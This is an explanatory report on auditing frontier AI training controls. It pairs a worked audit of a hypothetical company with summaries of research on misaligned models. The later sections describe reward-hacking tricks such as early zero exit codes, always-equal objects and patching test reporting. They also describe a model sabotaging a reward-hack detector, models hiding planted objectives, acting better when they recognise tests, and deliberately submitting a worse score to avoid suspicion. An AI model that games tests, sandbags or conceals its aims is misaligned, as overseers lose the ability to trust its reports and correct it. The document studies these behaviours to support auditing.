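Larch spends 60 days training a model by reinforcement learning. Its records list 1,200 changes to data, code and settings, 4,300 times a person read the weights, and 25 test environments. They also list four decisions to give more people access to the model: two inside the company, one for 1% of customers and one for everybody.

Before testing any of these records, the auditor checks that none are missing. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to collect the full set of releases from several systems, such as model registries and deployment logs, and compare the results. Larch's auditor also checks computing time and finds that the company's chips ran for 9.4 million hours during the period, but registered jobs account for only 9.1 million. Larch traces 280,000 of the missing hours to crashed jobs. The other 20,000 went to a fine-tuning run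 that nobody had registered or approved, so the auditor could not have found it by sampling approvals.

Anthropic disclosed a real gap of this kind in its August 2026 risk report. The gap covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that it lasted eleven months. An auditor who sampled only customers' chats could have found the filters working every time. A better test would list every route to the model and check the filters on each.

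The auditor also has to make sure early on that the logs will be kept. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's normal retention rule deletes key data from incident logs before anyone investigates. Larch usually deletes connection logs after 30 days, so the auditor asks it to keep them from the start of the run.

### Following one change

The auditor picks a change that raises the reward for finishing spreadsheet tasks in fewer steps and follows it from the request to the released model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends this kind of trace, which should connect the approval, the versions of code and data, the evaluation results and the release. At each step the auditor asks to see the actual file, because people tend to describe how a process is supposed to work.

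The change request includes the author's name and the reason for the change. A second engineer approved the change on March 12, the launch program accepted it on March 14, and it appears in the lineage record of every later checkpoint. But the merged file contains a line that is not in the approved file, because the author corrected a typo after the approval. Larch's software did not cancel the approval when the file changed.

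The correction was harmless, but it shows a fault in the control's design, because anyone could get a harmless change approved and then add something else. One example is enough to establish this, since the software treats every change the same way. The auditor then has a program compare the approved and merged versions of all 1,200 changes. It finds 31 others that somebody edited after approval, and Larch has to review each one.

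### Tests for the five objectives

The auditor tests the design of each control by finding out what it would allow, often by trying to break it. The auditor then tests whether the control operated as designed by examining what people and programs did during the 60 days.

| Objective | Test of design | Test of operation | Result at Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to the weights | Request access from a test account and try to approve it from the same account. | Match every read in the storage log to an approval or a registered job. | The system blocks self-approval. One person read a checkpoint two hours after their access should have ended. |
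| 2. Changes and the identity of the model | Follow one change from request to release. | Compare the approved and merged versions of all changes, read some in full, and recompute the released model's hash. | Approvals survive later edits. The hash matches. |
| 3. Division of duties | Try to give one test account two forbidden duties. | Search the history of permissions and approvals for forbidden pairs. | One engineer could both approve changes and run evaluations for six days. |
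| 4. Evaluation before use | Check that every rule for the model's behavior has a test, with a limit set in advance. | Examine all four access decisions, rerun an evaluation, and look for exceptions that nobody signed. | 140 employees kept using a model after its exception had expired. |
| 5. Containment | Look for indirect routes in the list of permitted connections, then try to reach an outside address. | Compare connection logs with the list and time the response to each alert. | The hourly connection check crashed in one environment and stayed off for two days. |

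The auditor starts with the storage log and looks for an approval for each read. Starting with the approvals and looking for matching reads would miss any read that nobody approved. A program can check all 4,300 reads in minutes, so there is no need to sample. The result depends on the log being accurate, so the auditor also checks who could have edited it.

The same applies to exceptions. Larch has nine signed exceptions on file, all with their paperwork in order. The auditor finds the expired one only by listing the models that employees are using and checking each for a current pass or exception. The auditor could also easily miss that an engineer held the forbidden pair of duties while covering for a colleague on leave, because nobody at Larch holds such a pair on the day of the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance sensibly tells auditors to review the history of permissions as well as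 the current list.

To check the released model, the auditor picks a customer-facing server without notice and hashes the model files on it with the auditor's own program. The hash matches the record of the compressed model. The auditor then repeats the compression from the evaluated checkpoint and gets the same file. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for hash checks at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands, but yearly checks are far too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year.

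### Repeating an evaluation

Larch's evaluators found that the model misreported its work in 14 of 3,000 tasks, within the limit of 20. To check whether the evaluators recorded the results honestly, the auditor reruns the evaluation on the same tasks and gets a similar number. The auditor then writes 3,000 new tasks of the same kind, in case the old ones leaked into the training data.

On the new tasks the model misreports its work 23 times, which is above the limit. But if the true rate was the same in both sets, a difference at least this large between them would occur by chance about one time in five. Together, the two sets have 37 cases in 6,000, or about 0.6%. A model with a true rate of 1%, the most Larch will accept, would produce 37 or fewer only about one time in 1,000. The auditor reports both results and concludes that the pass was probably sound. If the new tasks had produced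 40 cases, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference, and the auditor would look for leaked tasks.

Gomez and colleagues suggest some ways to test a release gate just by reading. The auditor looks for a time when the company's rules stopped or changed a release, and for any release that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved objection. If the rules have never changed a decision, the models may all have been good, or the limits may be too loose to stop anything.

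### What a clean sample proves

Some tests need a skilled person. A program can confirm that somebody approved a change, but an engineer has to judge whether the reviewer overlooked an obvious fault. If this takes two hours per change, the auditor can't do it for all 1,200 changes.

Suppose a share *p* of the reviews failed. The chance that *n* randomly chosen changes include no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

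*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Changes examined, with no failures | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 50 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 118 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 598 |

If a sample of 25 has no failures, there could still be more than 100 failed reviews among the 1,200. If the auditor finds one failure in a sample of 59, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to just under 8%. The auditor can't then draw another 59 and, if those have no failures, report only the second sample.

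The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the changes at random and that the control stayed the same throughout. If Larch had replaced its review system on day 30, the 59 samples would include about 30 from each system. The auditor could then say only that each system's failure rate was below about 10%.

The auditor can sample code changes, because there are many of them and they all go through the same process, but examines all four access decisions. If one of the four bypassed the gate, checking only two would give an even chance of finding it. Even if all four are clean, they are weak evidence about the fifth, because by the same formula the gate's failure rate could be as high as 53%. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests examining a representative set of releases, which is reasonable for a company with hundreds of small variants, but a frontier developer has few enough major releases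 that an auditor can examine each one.

A 1% failure rate would mean 12 failed reviews at Larch. That is too high for some changes, because a single change that exposes the model's private reasoning to the reward code can affect millions of training episodes. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad change among 1,200, the auditor would have to examine 1,140 of them. The auditor examines all 70 changes to reward code and all 11 changes made under emergency access, plus a random 59 of the rest. This takes 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person. Larch still depends on its automatic checks to catch a rare fault in the remaining changes, so the auditor needs to test those checks directly.

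### Planting a harmless fault

If no alarm went off during the run, either nothing went wrong or the alarms don't work. The auditor can check whether the alarms work by planting a fault. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends controlled tests of this kind, such as creating a mismatch between model versions and checking that the right people receive an alert in time. At Larch, only the head of internal audit and one member of the board committee know about the tests in advance.

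The auditor removes a small dataset from the configuration of a copied run, and the launch program blocks the run. In another copy, the auditor changes the reward code so that it receives the model's reasoning, and an automatic check also catches that change. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a program in a test environment tries to contact an outside address that the auditor controls. The security officer on duty stops the test 22 minutes later.

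Finally, the auditor uses a test account to request access to the weights, giving the reason as "checking something". An approver grants the request in 40 seconds. The record looks complete, with a requester, a reason and a second person's approval, so the auditor could hardly have found the problem by reading it.

A planted fault that nobody catches in a live run could end up in the model, so the auditor works on copies, gives each fault an expiry date and keeps a list of what to remove. Even if Larch catches 10 planted faults out of 10, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 74% of such faults. Catching 30 out of 30 would raise this figure to 90%.

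The test should cover everything from the fault to the response, because a good result for one component can't show how often the whole system would work. If a monitor flags 95% of faults but staff act on 60% of its alerts, the company stops 57% of faults. In April 2026, three days after publishing its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

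### The case for internal audit

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a lot, but an internal audit team can run these tests every month. Gomez and colleagues credit Schuett (2024) as among the first to argue that internal audit could cover risks at AI companies that tests of models leave out. Schuett also warned that audits could slow releases, that few auditors understand the technology, and that it is hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

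Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent chief audit executive could bring in outside specialists for technical work. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. The specialists would examine weights and sensitive test results in a "clean room", whose computers have no outside network connection and from which nobody can export data. This arrangement seems good because letting auditors copy the weights to a laptop would defeat the controls they are testing.

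In their sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days of work to audit a single type of dangerous-capability evaluation. At five working days a week, one auditor would need about 20 weeks, which is longer than the typical gap between major releases. A team of five could finish in about a month. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date quickest, because models and attack methods keep changing. Findings about who can approve a release should last longer.

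A company with an internal audit team still needs an outside auditor, because the internal team works for the company. But the outside auditor can repeat some of the internal team's tests and, if the results match, spend more time on the riskiest areas. US financial auditors already use internal auditors' work this way.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an outside audit can establish depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own statements.

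| Level | What the auditor can use | What the audit can still miss | Time and rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning, and some private documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
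| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several years, at several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
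| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Continuous, at several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

Larch's audit is roughly AAL-2. The auditor reran an evaluation and confirmed which model customers were using, but assumed that Larch was not trying to deceive anyone. If an executive had trained a secret model on chips rented elsewhere, comparing chip hours would not have revealed it. An auditor would need the higher levels to rule this out, where the methods include cryptographic records of what the chips computed. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China.

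"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Companies that want evidence about their controls should probably start with AAL-2, because AAL-1 auditors accept most of what a company tells them without checking it. The White House Accord doesn't define an auditor, so either level might satisfy it. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so auditors hired by the December 31 deadline that Stan reports are unlikely to finish one before spring 2027.

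### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the closest existing practice. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, such as by poisoning its successors' training data. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic (2025) argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR all the text redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

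For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also saw an internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception in its private reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

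METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, so that they could object to any they knew were wrong. Other auditors should do the same, since it takes almost no effort. METR had planned to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it completed only one interview. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing used for its models had grown.

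METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might follow misaligned goals almost automatically, without writing about them in its reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests might miss them.

In February 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6. METR agreed again, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a new one.

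METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognize them as tests. Other testing had also found mild misbehavior that the alignment tests had missed. Anthropic's evidence that the model could not do a junior researcher's job was mainly a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could soon do so. METR noted that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Even if nobody had changed an answer and the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed.

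In a later review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, METR (2026) found a simpler mistake. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. Financial auditors routinely trace figures back to their source, which is how they find this kind of error.

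These reviews mostly assess a company's argument and the evidence it supplies, rather than test whether the controls operated. METR's review missed the Opus 4.6 report's mistaken claim about how Anthropic trained the model's reasoning. Reading random inputs to the reward code, as Redwood Research later suggested, would probably have exposed the error. METR did recommend adversarial tests of Anthropic's code reviews, its scans of training tasks and its monitoring of Claude Code. It also suggested extending that monitoring from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

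METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. METR was free to say that a review was under way, though, so the public could have noticed if it never appeared. In the end, METR rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information. It wants companies' control over future reviews to be limited to redactions of that kind.

Access is improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so.

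### Can auditors avoid box-ticking?

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines could easily end up with one, because many of the steps only involve checking whether a policy exists or whether somebody has reviewed it in the past year. Larch could pass all of these steps even if its approvers accepted "checking something" as a reason to open the weights. A company that wants a clean report also has an incentive to hire the auditor who asks the fewest questions.

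Routine checks such as counting datasets or trying an outside connection would have caught several of the real failures. Following a checklist is more dangerous when the checklist is incomplete, as it was when OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update. Auditors therefore need the freedom to add tests and choose samples without notice.

The auditor should also report numbers. A board learns much more from "We examined 59 of 1,119 routine changes and found no failures" than from "change management is effective". The report should list what the auditor did not test and state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. At Larch, the findings about the released model would lapse when it was next fine-tuned, while those about the approval system could remain valid until Larch changed that system.

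Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could test audit firms by planting faults in a mock training pipeline and seeing which firms find them. Anthropic has run a similar exercise, in which teams searched a model for an objective that its researchers had planted.

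## Misaligned models that pass the controls: two experiments at Anthropic

A training run can make a model misaligned even when the company authorized every part of it. An auditor could then repeat nearly every test from the Larch example and find nothing wrong. Anthropic has made misaligned models on purpose in two experiments. One shows how ordinary-looking training can produce such a model, and the other shows what auditors need to find one.

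### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

The researchers began with a pretrained model and taught it some ways to cheat. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks. In another, the model trained on synthetic documents (invented articles and posts) that mentioned them. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production environments, choosing tasks they knew were open to these tricks.

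One trick relied on exit codes. A program returns a number when it ends, and zero means that nothing went wrong. The model could write a program that exited with zero before any test had run, and the reward code would count this as a pass. Another trick was to return an object defined as equal to anything, so that a check such as "is the answer 42?" always came out true. The model could also add a file that made the testing software report failures as passes.

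The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehavior, although the training had not rewarded that misbehavior. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned. It also cooperated with fictional criminals.

In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on the research project's own code and had to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that had never learned to cheat.

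This probably happened because the model had already learned from human writing that cheating goes along with other bad conduct. Training that rewards cheating may then strengthen a whole character, including traits the tasks never required. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior.

### Why it looked safe in chat

The researchers then trained the model to produce answers that score well on human preferences, which is a common form of safety training. The prompts were like those people type into a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through several steps.

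The remaining misbehavior was not necessarily rare. If a model sabotages one kind of task 12% of the time, 25 attempts at that task have a 96% chance of including at least one case. But evaluators will catch it only if they think to test that task and someone reads the code closely enough to recognize sabotage.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on harmful material, such as insecure code or fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and tried several ways to limit the resulting misalignment. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but gave more when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

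| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about being bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat answers | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
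| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row is fairly encouraging, since further training removed most of the problem. The other rows show the danger of mixing bad data with good, which is how an accident would probably happen in a real company. A tester who doesn't know about the fish recipes is unlikely to ask about fishing trips. The lineage record can therefore help testers choose their questions, if it describes the data in enough detail.

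### Which remedies worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the model from learning to cheat, and the second was to make safety training more varied, so that good behavior carried over to agentic work. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75–90%. This fits the explanation that the model had associated cheating with bad character, because a model with permission to cheat isn't breaking any rule.

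Outside attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their models often learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Four of the worst runs in which the prompt described the tricks averaged 4–6.4% misalignment across several tests. One small model that had learned the tricks from documents averaged 12.8%, mostly because it framed a fictional colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials. Another model became less misaligned than it had been at the start in one version of the experiment.

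The most extreme examples came from a version that Golechha and colleagues ran by accident, when a configuration error combined the documents with the prompts that described the tricks. Change management would have caught the error, although it turned out to be useful for the research.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so how well it works may depend on the model and the training tasks.

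Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model with about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this, defending the idea in debates and approving of its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. A company that had only asked the model what it believed would have concluded that the preparation had worked.

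When Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained with inoculation prompting, the prompt used in training could bring the misbehavior back, and so could some harmless prompts with similar wording. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, even though it had been trained on its own outputs, which reduced the effect. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. A company that uses inoculation prompts should record all of them and give the list to its evaluators.

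### What the five controls would have recorded

Suppose a company carried out the same training, but not as an experiment. Its engineers wrote programming tasks, and nobody noticed that the reward code counted an early exit as a pass. The company had all five kinds of control, and each operated as written, but all its release tests were conversations.

| Control objective | What the records would show | Why they would not reveal the misalignment |
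|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to the weights | Only approved people and registered jobs read the weights. | Nobody stole anything. |
| 2. Changes and the identity of the model | A second engineer approved the tasks and reward code. The released file's hash matches the tested one. | The code ran exactly as approved, including its flaw. |
| 3. Division of duties | Different people wrote, approved, evaluated and released the work. | None of them intended the result or noticed it. |
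| 4. Evaluation before use | The model passed every test on the list. | The list had no task in which an agent could sabotage code. |
| 5. Containment | The model reached only the systems its tests allowed. | It would not need to leave them to sabotage files it had permission to edit. |

Objective 4 is the most likely to stop this model, if somebody adds the right agentic tests. A good reviewer might also notice the flaw in the reward code. But a reviewer may spend half an hour on a task that the model then attempts thousands of times, and a training run can include many tasks. The company should assume that reviewers will miss some flaws.

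The company can look for cheating during the run. If someone reads 300 random high-scoring attempts each day, they have about a 95% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 1% of them. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, cheating eventually appeared in almost 100% of attempts, so reading nearly any one of them would have revealed it. The company could stop the run when confirmed cheating passes a set limit, then fix the reward code and continue from an earlier checkpoint.

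This works only for tricks the reader recognizes. AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it may miss cases. Automated monitors are still worth using, since nobody can read every attempt. The reader should concentrate on attempts that scored well in a surprising way, such as a very short program that passed a hard test.

### A blind audit at Anthropic

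In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether people could find misalignment planted in a model. One group trained the model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the objective was.

The hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Synthetic documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

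Each team had three days. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fastest took about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tested the model's behavior and examined its internals with sparse autoencoders, which break the numbers inside a model into features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. A team that found a feature related to reward models' biases could use it to decide what to search for in the data. The data contained documents that described the biases outright, so the right search could uncover most of the answer.

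Marks and colleagues also tried the simpler trick of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. To do this, an auditor needs control over the conversation's format, which ordinary customer access often does not allow.

The game alone is weak evidence that auditors need deep access, though it is often taken as proof. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a 25% chance of being the one that failed. The teams also differed in skill. The secret-loyalty experiment by Lamerton and Roger strengthens the case, because inspecting the data worked much better there than talking to the model.

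### Newer audits

Researchers have since built enough test models to compare auditing methods more systematically. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open copy of the Marks model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could practice on it. In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues followed with a larger test, *AuditBench*, for which they planted 14 hidden behaviors in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviors included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

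The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could choose what to ask and received one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many unfinished texts for the target to complete, raised the rate to 58%. These rates are somewhat inflated because the agent had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A stronger auditor would probably do better.

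Access to the models' internals helped less than one might expect. It improved results on some of the easier models, but one tool meant to push the target toward honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes neglected a useful tool or missed the important part of the tool's output. A company therefore can't meet an auditor's need for access just by handing over more data, because the auditor also needs people or agents who have practiced with the tools.

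The results depended heavily on whether a model had learned the planted behavior from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool found the behavior in up to 86.6% of attempts on models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods for training the model not to confess.

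Companies can train better auditing agents, but this training can go wrong like any other training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an agent for finding concerning behavior or identifying a planted behavior. The agent learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and they devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms. The resulting small model matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

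A company that relies on an automated auditor should test it on models with no planted fault as well as on models with one. Otherwise an auditor that always reports a problem would get a perfect score.

### Why a planted objective may be easier to find

In these games somebody knows what is wrong with the model, and the auditors usually know that there is a problem to find. An auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking. If the auditor finds nothing in three days, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something.

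When an objective is planted, the training data also tends to describe it. Searching for "reward model bias" would find many of the documents in the Marks experiment. In the reward-hacking experiment, the data might contain plenty about passing tests but nothing about sabotaging safety research, because the sabotage was a side effect. The auditor could find the cheating in the records but would have to test the model to learn what other misbehavior it had led to.

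Misalignment that arises by accident may also lack a single aim. A model might cheat at programming, exaggerate its results in office work and behave well elsewhere. Telling an auditor to find "the hidden objective" of such a model could mislead them.

However, accidental misalignment may be easier to find than planted misalignment, as long as models reason openly and nobody trains them to hide it. Researchers trained the models with planted behaviors to conceal them, whereas bad intentions often appeared in the private reasoning of the model in the reward-hacking experiment. This is another reason not to give the reward code access to private reasoning. Still, auditors should not use a high success rate on planted behaviors to estimate how often they would catch natural ones.

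### Tests that the model recognizes

All of these audits assume that a model's behavior under test is evidence of how it behaves in use. This assumption is less safe than it used to be, because models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

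*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes system cards that report related signs in more recent models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internals found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. Claude Fable 5's internal patterns differed between tasks that were easier to cheat on and tasks that were harder. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

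A model that can recognize tests is dangerous if it behaves better when it thinks someone is grading it. Recognizing a test is not misbehavior in itself, since the model could carry on as usual. Suppose a model misreports its work in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and is honest in all of those. Testing would find about 15 cases in 3,000 tasks, a rate of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the true rate. With its limit of 20 cases, the illustrative release gate would pass this model about nine times out of ten.

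More test tasks of the same kind would not fix this. Evaluators can instead make tests more like real work, compare test results with logs from internal use, or suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The logs are also an imperfect check, because a model may suspect that someone reads them. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

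### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will score well. Most of the time both lead to the same behavior, so ordinary tests can't separate them. Telling the model that they differ does not work well either. GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

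The researchers therefore changed what the models believed before the test by training two copies of the same model on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. If a model aimed only to do what its developers wanted, it should not have broken its promise more often just because the grader rewarded finishing the task.

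They applied this to checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint believed that evaluators rewarded honesty, it would have looked honest to them. On neutral questions of programming style, later checkpoints also chose what the grader preferred more often on average, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training an open model from OpenAI to cheat raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

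The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that customers used. The method also depends on synthetic documents changing what a model believes, and Jose and Stastny showed that such documents can change what a model says without having the expected effect on later training. But when Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it identified the right party, which makes the main result more credible.

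The finding may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that a company should measure its own checkpoints rather than assume the effect is present or absent.

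### How training can favor a trait that nobody rewarded

A reviewer could read every line of the reward code and find nothing that rewards thinking about the grader. The trait can still spread if it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In a simple form, where each attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

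Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here Δ*z* is the change in the share of attempts that have the trait, and *w̄* is the average reward. The covariance on the right is positive if attempts with the trait earn more reward than attempts without it.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.016, so after one round the share rises by about 3 points, to 23%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 61% after ten rounds.

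*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the idea in a toy model in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and those that correlated negatively with it became rarer, though neither kind was rewarded or penalized directly. A trait could not spread if no attempt showed it at the start. A company therefore has reason to look for bad traits early, while they are still rare enough to remove easily.

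Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a broader framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. A trick for one type of programming task earns reward only on that type, while working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on many types.

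This seems to conflict with the finding that more varied safety training helped in the reward-hacking experiment. Both could be true, because variety favors whichever general strategy earns the most reward. That could be doing the task honestly if the graders are accurate, or it may be looking for flaws if many graders have them. Variety is therefore a poor substitute for fixing the reward code.

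The framework also suggests that a company could have a monitor label a sample of attempts for a few traits, such as reasoning about the grader or falsely claiming to have done work, and calculate each week whether attempts with these traits earn more reward. If they do, the company would be warned before the trait became common. The company would still have to choose the traits in advance, and a monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning would miss some of them.

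### Do procedural controls bear on alignment?

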